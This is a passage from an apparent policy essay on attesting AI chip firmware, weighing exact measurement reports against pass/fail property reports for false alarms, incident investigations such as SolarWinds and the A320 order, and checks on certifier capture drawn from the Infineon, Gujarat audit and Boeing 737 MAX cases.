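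The user also asked NVIDIA what measurement 9 covers. NVIDIA publishes this information for its network cards. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* identifies measurement 2 on one card as a hash of the firmware and measurement 3 as a hash of its configuration. An investigator can use these descriptions to tell whether someone has changed the code or only a setting. A regulator that receives a GPU's exact measurements without such descriptions may know which measurement is wrong but not what it covers.

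NVIDIA lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It tells users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the problem persists. This is sensible advice for a customer, but it means many mismatches will disappear before anyone finds the cause.

### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter because altered chips are probably much rarer than faulty or repaired ones. Suppose that someone has altered 5 of 10,000 chips, that attestation catches all 5, and that 1% of the other chips fail for innocent reasons. (These numbers are invented.) The innocent failures come to 9,995 × 0.01, or about 100, so the regulator gets about 105 alarms, of which 5 are real. The share of real alarms is

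5 / (5 + 99.95) ≈ 4.8%.

An attestation with a 1% false-alarm rate sounds accurate, yet more than 95% of its alarms are false.

| Innocent chips that fail | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

Alarms can be worth investigating even when most are false. If, as assumed earlier, an inspection costs 1 unit and finding a problem is worth 50, inspecting all 105 chips costs 105 units and returns 250. But if another 1% of chips fail for innocent reasons every week, the regulator gets about 5,200 false alarms a year. If it found all the altered chips in the first week, later inspections would find nothing.

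The false-alarm argument also applies to property reports, because a repaired chip that doesn't match its reference values fails the property too. Exact reports can help the regulator clear false alarms. Suppose 90 of the 100 innocent failures come from repaired chips with old drivers. If the regulator can see the driver version and which measurement changed, it can ask those operators to update and then check again. That leaves about 15 alarms, a third of them real. If the regulator sees only "fail", the verifier has to sort the alarms first.

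Exact data causes more trouble when a regulator is tempted to run many tests on it. Besides matching reference values, the regulator could look for anomalies such as rare builds, sudden changes, and odd combinations of driver and vBIOS. If it ran twenty independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of the innocent chips would fail at least one. That would produce about 1,820 false alarms, and only about 0.3% of all alarms would be real. A regulator with a small staff would learn more from testing one well-chosen property.

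### Turning tests into properties

The verifier can run many of these tests itself and send the regulator only the results. Each test needs different data and misses some anomalous builds.

| Property | What the verifier needs | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| "On the certified list" | The certifier's list | An approved build on the wrong chip |
| "Approved for this chip model" | A separate list for each model | An old approved build that someone has reinstalled |
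| "The same build as at least 1,000 other chips" | Counts from many fleets | An altered build that is widespread |
| "Unchanged since the last report" | The chip's previous measurements | A build that was already wrong in the first report |

The 1,000-chip test hides the build's name but still exposes small groups of chips that share a build. If the test counts only the four-build fleet, the chips on builds W and X pass and the 100 chips on Y and Z fail, although all four builds are approved. The first thousand chips to receive any new release also fail. The certifier could exempt new releases for a few weeks, but an attacker could then use an altered build during that time if it passed for a new release. A large operator could also defeat the test by installing the same unusual build on 1,001 of its own chips. Requiring the build to appear at several unrelated operators would make that harder.

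Google already runs a version of the "unchanged" test on some of its virtual machines. It takes baseline measurements from the image that a machine first boots from, which it trusts implicitly, and compares later boots with that baseline. The early and late parts of the boot each get a separate pass or failure. A planned operating system update also causes a failure, so the user has to reset the baseline afterwards.

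To cut down these failures, Google Cloud's *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* combines the test with a list of known good measurements:

1. The user installs an update on one machine and adds its new measurements to the list.
2. The user updates the remaining machines, which then fail the "unchanged" test.
3. A small program looks up each machine's new measurements. If they are on the list, the machine adopts them as its baseline, and if not, the program shuts it down.

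An AI chip scheme could use the property "unchanged, or changed to a certified build" in the same way. Routine updates would no longer raise an alarm, but neither would a return to an old certified build, which the "unchanged" test alone would catch. To catch these rollbacks, the verifier could add the property "no older than the build in the last report". A drawback of the "unchanged" test is that a chip can pass it by never installing security fixes.

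The certifier would also have to control the list. In Google's tutorial, the user installs an unapproved system kernel, turns off the security feature that stops it from starting, and adds the resulting measurements to the list. The machine then starts normally. That is reasonable for someone managing their own machines, but in a regulatory scheme, an operator with the same power could approve its own exceptions.

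The draft by Voit and colleagues argues in general for reporting test results instead of raw data. It recommends that a result distinguish between states only if the difference could change what the recipient does, which is very close to the same-action test. It also warns that without clear definitions, verifiers will pass on plenty of raw information that recipients mostly can't interpret, and measurement 9 is a good example. But the rule requires someone to know in advance what the recipient might do, and a regulator looking for anomalies often doesn't know that.

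### Patterns that nobody specified

Suppose 30 chips switch from build W to build X every Friday night and back every Monday morning. Both builds are on the certified list and run on more than 1,000 other chips. The chips fail the "unchanged" test twice a week, but so does any chip each time it installs an update. With exact reports over several weeks, the regulator could notice that the same 30 chips were alternating between the same two builds. The operator might be running a harmless test at weekends, or somebody might be using the chips for work that the operator hasn't disclosed.

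Once someone has noticed the pattern, the certifier can write a property for it, such as "no more than one change of build a month". The hard part is noticing it, and pseudonymous labels would be enough for that, because the regulator only needs to see that the chips keep returning to the same two builds.

Other patterns appear only when the regulator combines firmware reports with its own records. For example, the 12 chips on build Z may all have arrived in one shipment, or the same contractor may have serviced all of them. The verifier may not have the shipping and inspection records, and the regulator may be unwilling or legally unable to share them. The verifier could search for strange patterns on the regulator's behalf, but with less information.

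An open-ended search will also turn up coincidences. There are about 2 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 12 chips from 10,000, so some group of 12 will always have something odd in common. A regulator should treat such a pattern as a lead, and test it against new reports or ask the operator a quick question before sending an inspector. Exact reports are therefore most useful for this purpose to a regulator with analysts who can follow up leads.

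## Investigating incidents

After an incident, a regulator has something more definite to look for than an odd pattern. Suppose that a group of chips has leaked a customer's data, or has returned wrong results for a week, and the firmware is one of the suspects. An investigator would want to establish:

1. which build was running on those chips at the time;
2. which other chips ran it;
3. when each chip started running it;
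4. who installed it;
5. whether the same build misbehaves again under the same conditions.

### What past reports can answer

| Question | Past property reports | Past exact reports | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which build ran? | One of the approved builds, if the chip passed | The build itself | None |
| Which other chips ran it? | Unknown, if several builds are approved | Every chip that reported it | None |
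| Since when? | Only the date of a change between pass and fail | Some time between two reports | Logs, for the exact time |
| Who installed it? | No answer | No answer | Access logs and update records |
| Does it happen again? | Every approved build is a candidate | One build to test | A copy of the firmware, the settings and the workload |

Past property reports help most when a chip has failed one. If the chip passed on 3 March and failed on 4 March, and the certifier's list hadn't changed, the investigator knows that the firmware changed between those two checks. If the chip passed every time, the investigator can rule out unapproved firmware at the times of the checks, but not a switch from one approved build to another.

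Exact reports can also miss a build. Suppose an intruder loads a different build for six hours a day, and the verifier requests one report a day at a random time. One report has a 25% chance of revealing the other build, and ten days of reports have a 94% chance. If the verifier always asks at noon, the intruder can run the other build at other times. Property reports taken at the same random times would be just as likely to reveal an unapproved build, but they would never reveal a switch to another approved one.

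Neither kind of report shows who changed the firmware, but exact reports can narrow the search. For example, if 30 chips changed builds between two checks on the same night, investigators can look up who had access to those machines that night. If the change was made earlier, at the chipmaker, the operator's logs will show only a routine update.

Investigators need a copy of the firmware to reproduce a fault, and a hash can only confirm that they have the right copy. Knowing the exact build matters most when a fault is intermittent. If a fault appears in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs of the right build for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If property reports leave 20 candidate builds, they may need 3,000 runs of each, or 60,000 in total. They might also stop after 3,000 clean runs of the wrong build and conclude that the firmware was sound.

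### The Airbus A320 order

In November 2025, aviation regulators used an exact software version to direct an emergency response. An Airbus A320 had pitched down without a command and briefly lost a little altitude. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a flight-control computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order covering A319, A320 and A321 aircraft.

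EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that order in July, identifies the affected computer by its version, L104, and by two part numbers. Airlines had to replace it with version L103+ before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The American regulator adopted the same order. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that it covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States and that about 550 of them might need the work, which would take three hours per aircraft. Grounding aircraft by model alone would have stopped all 2,007, more than three and a half times the number that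 might need the work.

Airlines could fix newer aircraft in a few hours at most, essentially by reversing a recent update, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Older aircraft needed new hardware. A chip scheme that automatically failed any return to an earlier build would penalise operators for obeying a similar order to reverse an update, so it would need a way to make exceptions.

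The regulators did not need a list of which aircraft had the faulty version, however. EASA publicly identified the version and left airlines to find it on their own aircraft, and the FAA only estimated how many American aircraft might need the work. A chip regulator that received property reports could issue the same kind of order if somebody told it which build was at fault.

### The SolarWinds directive

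In the SolarWinds case, the American government also requested reports of software versions. Russia's foreign intelligence service had inserted a backdoor into Orion, a SolarWinds product that many federal agencies used. On 13 December 2020, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down Orion versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1 immediately.

Agencies had until noon the next day to confirm that they had done so and to report any copy of a particular Orion file with a particular hash. The reporting form covered the versions and numbers of affected installations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug* (2020). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed the reports of 24 major agencies.

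Five days after the directive, CISA narrowed the range to five releases and said that the others did not contain the backdoor. Its current guidance also gives the version number of one component file in each release. Releases 2020.2 and 2020.2 HF1 have the same number for that file, so an investigator who knew only that number couldn't tell which release an agency had installed. This is another reason for chip records to include measurements as well as version numbers.

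The response also depended on which versions agencies had previously run. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) put installations of other releases in a separate group only if they had never run an affected one. An agency that had moved to a clean release in November still had to investigate, because the attackers might have used the backdoor in October to install another way in. Neither a report of the agency's current version nor a property report showing that it now ran approved software would have shown that it had run an affected release.

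An agency could learn from its Orion version only that it had been exposed. To find out whether the attackers had gone further, it had to examine computer memory, user accounts and stored network traffic. CISA's rules for restarting Orion depended on the results. CISA also warned that even the repaired release carried some risk, because the attackers had long had access to SolarWinds' build process and might know of other flaws in the software.

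### The Hot Lotto fraud

Knowing the exact version would probably have been less useful in the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States. An insider altered the software on computers that drew lottery numbers so he could predict the results on certain dates. The software had passed certification. Investigators exposed the alteration by examining a machine that one of the lotteries had kept.

If the certifier approved the altered software, even a perfect record of versions would have shown an approved build on every machine. The investigators needed the code itself. For AI chips, somebody therefore has to keep a copy of every build that has run, and an investigator should secure the suspect machines before anyone reinstalls their software. The investigator should secure the host computer as well as the GPU, because the driver loads some of the GPU's firmware from the host.

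A chipmaker or certifier could store copies of the firmware builds without telling the regulator which chip runs which build. But if it stored twenty builds, investigators would need the chip's exact firmware version to know which one to examine first.

### Retrieving versions after an incident

Chipmakers and operators have a strong reply to these cases. Investigators need to retrieve exact versions after an incident, but that doesn't require operators to report them beforehand. With evidence lockers, operators would send the regulator only property reports and keep the exact reports for investigators to retrieve, which avoids creating a central file that attackers might steal. The A320 and SolarWinds cases support this reply because the authorities named the versions first and then relied on airlines or agencies to look them up.

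For retrieval to work as well as advance reporting, four conditions have to hold:

- The records are complete.
- The operator can prove that nobody has rewritten them.
- The regulator has a legal power to demand them.
- The answer arrives soon enough to be useful.

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) found that federal agencies had preserved data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that one official called log retention a particular challenge in the SolarWinds investigation, and that half of the 24 agencies said gaps in their network and log coverage had prevented a quicker response. Most of these logs recorded network activity, and a firmware history would be much smaller and easier to keep. But if nobody ever asks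 an operator for its firmware history, the operator may not notice that it has stopped recording it.

Records also have to go back far enough to cover attacks that are discovered late. GAO dates the break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019 and the attackers' use of the backdoor to early 2020, but CISA did not alert agencies until December 2020. An operator that deleted its records after six months would have had none from the start of such an attack.

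Daily property reports would help the regulator check for missing exact reports. If it has received a property report from each of 10,000 chips every day for 30 days, the operator should be able to produce 300,000 matching exact reports. The regulator could easily spot a missing one, at least if each property report carries a serial number or the nonce from the exact report it is based on.

The operator also has to show that the records are the original ones, particularly if it may be at fault. The daily digests proposed earlier for evidence lockers are a form of sealed commitment and would let the regulator check this.

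CISA could demand answers from federal agencies because American law authorises emergency directives and requires agencies to comply. This power covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. For cloud systems, agencies had to contact the providers, so an answer might pass through two organisations before it reached CISA. Answers to a chip regulator could pass through more, for example if a company leases chips from one cloud provider and rents them out to others, so the regulator would need the power to demand records from whoever holds them.

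A regulator also needs a rule for missing records. It could presume that any chip without a record ran the flawed build, and require the operator to do the same. CISA did something similar at first when it told agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised. This would give operators a reason to keep good records, although it would be harsh on an operator that lost them by accident, such as in a fire.

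### UN Regulation 156

The car industry already uses a compromise between exact and coarse reporting. UN Regulation 156, on software updates in vehicles, provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, which the carmaker defines. The X is the number of the regulation that the software has to satisfy. For example, "R79SWIN 0024" is for software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering (Zastrow, 2021, slides from the carmaker Stellantis). Authorities can check at a car's periodic inspection whether its software is authorised.

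According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, the identifier doesn't have to reveal the exact versions, but the vehicle manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions it stands for. In practice, the manufacturer needs a register that links each identifier to its versions. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets a manufacturer keep supporting material itself if the approval authority can inspect it at the time of approval. The manufacturer must then keep that material for at least ten years after production of that type of vehicle ends.

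The regulation also allows an alternative closer to exact reporting. If a vehicle does not store its RXSWINs, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the approval authority and renew the declaration whenever they change. The versions must also be easy to read through the vehicle's diagnostic port. United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) records that changes to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026. One proposal about the amended text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would drop the requirement to renew the declaration at every update, on the grounds that manufacturers already declare the versions under each relevant regulation.

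An AI chip scheme could work in much the same way, with the chip reporting a property and the chipmaker keeping a register of the builds that have it. But if an identifier covers two versions, the register lists both, and an investigator can't tell from it which one a particular vehicle was running on a given date. A chip scheme would therefore also need a history of the builds each chip has run, which the operator or the verifier is better placed to keep.

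Leaving the only register with the chipmaker would be risky. The chipmaker may itself be under investigation, or an intruder who has broken into its systems, as happened at SolarWinds, could alter both the register and the firmware. Keeping a second copy with the certifier would make tampering harder. The scheme should also state that the regulator can consult the register after an incident, not only when it approves a build.

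### Waiting for 40 operators

A regulator that holds exact reports can find every chip that ran build Y in a few minutes. A regulator that relies on retrieval has to ask. Suppose it asks 40 operators, each of which takes an average of one day to answer, and that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which many answers come early and a few come very late. (These assumptions are invented.) The expected wait for the last answer is then

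1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40 ≈ 4.3 days.

About 25 of the 40 operators answer on the first day, and 36 have answered after about 2.2 days. The last four take almost another 2.2 days.

How much the delay matters depends on what the regulator is waiting to do. If operators can remove the flawed build themselves as soon as they find it, the average delay per chip is about one day. The regulator can shorten this by ordering the removal before asking questions, as CISA did. If the regulator needs complete information before it can act, such as to see whether an attack is confined to one shipment of chips, it has to wait the full 4.3 days.

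Suppose that an urgent incident happens once every two years and that each day of delay costs 100 units. Holding exact reports in advance would save about 50 units a year if the delay is one day, and about 215 if it is 4.3 days. If storing and guarding the reports, plus the risk of a leak, would cost more than that, the regulator should rely on retrieval. If the incident is over and the regulator is deciding whether to revoke a licence in six months' time, the delay does almost no harm, provided that the evidence is safe.

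Requesting records from an operator also alerts its staff. An employee who had installed a modified build would learn from the request that the regulator was interested in that build. He might be unable to rewrite the firmware history, but he could still erase a host computer's disk or reload the chip. A regulator can search its own records without alerting anyone. If it has to request them, it could hide its interest by demanding every operator's records for a whole quarter, but this would disclose far more about operators' configurations than a narrow request.

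Retrieval is hardest when the regulator doesn't yet know which build is at fault. Suppose 12 chips belonging to several operators malfunction, and all 12 were running build X, which 29% of all chips run. If chips received their builds independently, the chance of this coincidence would be 0.29¹², or about 1 in 3 million. If all 12 had been running build W, which 70% of chips run, the chance would be 1.4%, so the evidence against the build would be much weaker. Chips in the same data centre usually receive the same update, so the actual chance of a coincidence is higher in both cases.

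For this comparison, the regulator needs exact versions from the operators whose chips malfunctioned and only rough figures on how common each build is elsewhere. If it already receives fleet totals for each named build, it can question three or four operators instead of 40.

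## Checking the certifier's judgement

Identifying the build a chip ran doesn't show whether anyone should have approved it. In the Hot Lotto fraud, for example, the altered software had passed certification. A regulator that accepts property reports relies on such approvals every day.

Few regulators can evaluate firmware themselves, so a regulator with exact reports may also rely on a certifier. But if it begins to doubt the approval of build Y, it can hire another laboratory to examine Y and restrict the chips running Y in the meantime. A regulator with property reports doesn't know which chips run Y, so it has to trust the certifier about every passing chip or about none.

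Property reports also look the same whether the certifier is careful or careless, because the regulator sees "pass" either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that chipmakers submit 100 builds, 5 of which have a serious fault. If the certifier approves every sound build and catches 90% of the faulty ones, about 0.5% of the approved builds will be faulty, compared with 5% if it approves everything.

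A certifier can make an honest mistake. It can also approve builds it should reject because the companies that pay it influence its decisions, which economists call capture. Or its approval can go out of date when someone discovers a fault after the evaluation. Better tests reduce honest mistakes but do little about a certifier that has a reason to ignore the results.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

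Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and use them to sign messages. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a security research company, disclosed a flaw in the cryptographic library on Infineon's chips. The time taken by one step in making a signature depended on a secret number. An attacker who held a probe near the chip for a few minutes could record its electromagnetic emissions and work out the signing key. The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill.

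The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, there was a 98% chance that at least one would find it. Either the real chance per evaluation was far lower, or the evaluators tended to miss the same things, in which case later evaluations added very little to the first.

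Knowing the exact firmware version would not have helped anyone before the flaw was disclosed, but it was useful immediately afterwards. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), identifies affected products by firmware version, including YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware before 5.7.0. Owners could check their keys against this record if they knew the version, but not if they knew only that the chip inside had a certificate.

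The case also shows how an approval goes out of date. Infineon had written a corrected library, but as far as NinjaLab knew at the time, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A property report that guaranteed "runs certified firmware" would have passed the flawed library and failed the corrected one. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's federal security office had apparently certified some products with the flaw, and these needed a new certificate because they met the criteria only with updated software. A certifier of AI chip firmware would need a quick way to approve small fixes, or operators would have to choose between installing a fix and passing the check.

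### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Companies often pay the certifiers who judge their products. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit yearly emissions audits. The plants in the study normally chose and paid their own auditors.

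The old system had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. So many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

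The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
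- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reforms reduced such false reports by about 80%.

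When auditors reported false readings, they most often chose values just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The reforms didn't end false reporting. But some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the reformed one. So the reforms probably didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

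Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's penalties, which gave mainly the dirtiest plants reason to fear accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

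The experiment can't show how much the back-checks contributed, because the researchers introduced the reforms together. They doubt that back-checks alone would do much, since an auditor who needs a plant to hire him again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone would also fail, because a plant could undo its effect with side payments.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a back-check of one of their clients, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

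Capture is harder to prevent in firmware auditing than in pollution auditing. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading in a day with the same kind of instrument. Evaluating a firmware build might take months, and two competent laboratories could disagree, so a fair accuracy bonus would be difficult to design. A Gujarat audit team could have up to 15 clients a year and survive losing one, while a laboratory that specialises in AI chip firmware might depend on one client for most of its income.

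### Companies that approve their own products

Capture is a greater risk when the certifier's staff work for the company they are judging. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work, because they know the product well and the FAA has limited staff. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how this worked for an aircraft model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people.

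In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure". The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff for about 1,500 representatives. In several cases, the representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to.

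The committee's staff do not blame delegation for everything that went wrong. They found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so a regulator can be captured as well as a certifier. The FAA was also entitled to know exactly which design it was approving, but it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight-control software involved in the crashes until after the first one. Exact information is much less useful to a regulator that lacks the engineers to examine it.

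The case is also a warning about back-checks. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to move staff from reviewing designs before approval to auditing them afterwards. They argued that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that many aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. An earlier government audit had found that the FAA's oversight often found minor problems such as paperwork errors. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, judged those processes "not effective", although it concerned Boeing's factories rather than its designs.

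NVIDIA has even more roles in attestation, since it writes the firmware, issues the reference values and runs the verification service. Each chip signs its measurements with certificates that depend on NVIDIA's own root of trust, the key that gives the others their authority. In announcing its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, NVIDIA described the outcome as a pass or fail, and a pass as evidence of a "known-good configuration".

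"Good" here means that the firmware matches what NVIDIA expects. That is useful to a customer who fears that a cloud company has tampered with a chip, because NVIDIA has little reason to hide the tampering. It is less useful to a regulator that wants to know whether NVIDIA's own firmware contains a fault or an undisclosed function. If a regulator treated this result as a certificate of safe behaviour, NVIDIA would be the only certifier of its own firmware.

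An exact report would remove only part of the regulator's dependence on NVIDIA. The regulator could compare the measurements with the reference values itself and catch a wrong verdict from NVIDIA's service. But the reference values and the chip's certificates would still come from NVIDIA, and a perfect match would not show what the firmware does. NVIDIA has published the source code of its monitoring agent so that outsiders can check what data it collects, but that code doesn't show what the firmware does either. To find out, the regulator needs somebody independent to test the firmware.

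### Testing what a product does

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why such a test should cover products in ordinary use. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

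The researchers exposed the fraud by measuring what the cars did, without needing to know the software version or read the code. A list of the exact version in every car would not have exposed it, because each car ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

Firmware on an AI chip could also behave differently during an evaluation. To check for this, a regulator could rent working chips under another name, run tasks with known answers, and compare the results, speed and power use with those from the certifier's laboratory. This would reveal a fault that affects ordinary work, but it would probably miss a function that responds only to a secret command.

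### What a back-check requires

To re-examine an approved build, a regulator, or a laboratory working for it, needs three things:

1. It has to know which build the certifier approved. Otherwise the certifier or the chipmaker could hand over a cleaner one.
2. It needs access to the build, including a copy of the firmware, hardware to run it on and perhaps the source code. Roche found the Infineon flaw by studying an openly programmable smart card with a similar chip, which let him work out how the library made its signatures.
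3. It needs a legal right to test the build, because software licences often forbid reverse engineering.

None of this requires the regulator to know which chips run which build. The certifier's list is enough, so a property report is compatible with back-checks as long as the certifier has to open its list. The chipmaker can also keep most of the list confidential with a procedure like this one:

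1. The certifier gives the regulator a sealed commitment to each approved build's hash, made in the same way as the daily digests for evidence lockers.
2. The regulator picks a few of the commitments at random.
3. The certifier opens those commitments to a laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the chipmaker supplies the firmware.
4. The laboratory checks that the firmware has the committed hash, then tests it.
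5. The laboratory reports the results to the regulator, and names a build only if it fails.

The certifier can't substitute a different build after the draw, because the new build's hash would not match the commitment. The regulator also has to confirm that the verifier uses the same list. To check this, the regulator could load an unapproved build onto its own chip and see whether the verifier passes it.

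The laboratory could leak a chipmaker's source code, but the chipmaker also has to trust the original certifier with it, and a random check exposes only a few builds at a time. The leak is a greater concern if the laboratory also works for a competitor. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks belonged to a separate class of auditors that could never audit the plants in the study, and a chip scheme could use a similar rule.

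### Sampling 20 approved builds

Suppose that a certifier has approved 20 builds and that one of them is bad. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A regulator that tests 5 at random has a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of picking the bad one. If it makes four independent draws of 5, the chance of picking it at least once is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

Independent draws waste some effort because the regulator may test the same build twice. Unlike a plant's pollution, which can change from month to month, a build with a given hash never changes. If the regulator tests only builds it hasn't tested before, it covers all 20 in four rounds.

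Both figures depend on the test always recognising a bad build. The Infineon case suggests that the chance of recognising a subtle flaw may be tiny. The table is based on the assumption that repeated tests of the same build succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that a test reveals the fault | One round of 5 | Four independent rounds | Four rounds without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 68% | 100% |
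| 50% | 12.5% | 41% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 1% | 1% |

When tests are weak, the regulator gains more from improving them than from extra rounds. It also has a reason to retest some old builds when researchers develop new attacks, since retesting would reveal approvals that had gone out of date.

A back-check is more likely to expose a certifier that is regularly careless than one that has made a single mistake. If 4 of the 20 builds were bad and the test always worked, one round of 5 builds would catch at least one bad build 72% of the time.

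The regulator should sample from the list of builds, not from the chips in use. If a bad build runs on only 12 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 5 chips has a 0.6% chance of including one of them. Sampling from the list gives a rare build the same chance of being picked as a common one.

Back-checks can also deter a captured certifier before they find anything. If approving a bad build earns it 1 unit and there is a 25% chance that the regulator will find out, a penalty of more than 4 units outweighs the gain on average. If the chance is 68%, a penalty of about 1.5 units is enough. The threat does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because the certifier doesn't know it is making one.

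The regulator could plant faults to measure how often the certifier honestly misses them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A pollution regulator can't easily do this to a working factory, but a chip regulator could have a laboratory add a known fault to a build and submit it for certification. If the certifier caught 6 of 10 planted faults, the regulator would have a rough estimate of what share of real faults it misses. The builds would need a test signature that ordinary chips reject, and the certifier must not be able to use that signature to identify them.

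### Several certifiers and a common fund

Adding certifiers helps only with the right rule for combining their decisions. Suppose three certifiers each independently approve 10% of faulty builds and reject 5% of sound ones.

| A build passes if it has approval from | Faulty builds that pass | Sound builds that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one certifier | 27% | 0.01% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
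| All three | 0.1% | 14% |

If one approval is enough, a chipmaker can take a rejected build to the next certifier, so having three certifiers is worse than having one. Certifiers may also compete for business by being lenient. Requiring two approvals looks like a good compromise in this example, but only if the certifiers make different mistakes. If all three use the same methods, they may all miss the same flaw, as the evaluators of Infineon's library did. A regulator would do better to choose certifiers with different methods, for example one that reads source code and another that attacks the finished chip.

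The ring-signature proof described earlier would suit this arrangement. It shows only that a chip runs some build on an agreed list. Chen and colleagues point out that it needs no single authority that everybody trusts, because each side can choose its own advisers on which configurations to accept. The regulator could therefore list only the builds that two certifiers of its choice had both approved.

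A common fund deals with capture more directly. Every chipmaker pays a fee into it, and the regulator assigns the certifiers and pays them from it at a fixed rate. If certifiers evaluated 20 builds a year at $500,000 each and the fund covered 5 million chips, the fee would be $2 per chip. These figures are invented too. The rate should be the same whether a build passes or fails, and high enough for the certifier to do the work properly.

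A laboratory may need months to learn how a chipmaker's firmware works, so assigning a new certifier to every build would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A certifier could, for example, keep the same chipmaker for three years and then move to another. In that time its staff could become friendly with the chipmaker's engineers or start hoping for jobs there, so the regulator would still need back-checks. The back-checking laboratories could also be captured over time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their own results might weaken in the longer run if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

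## Export control and domestic rules

An export-control agency mainly wants to know where an AI chip is, which chip it is and who is using it, and perhaps whether a performance limit is active. A domestic regulator is more likely to ask whether a chip has the latest security fixes or what happened in an incident. Under the same-action test, a property report is enough if the regulator would treat every build that could produce a "pass" alike, so it may be enough for some of these questions but not others.

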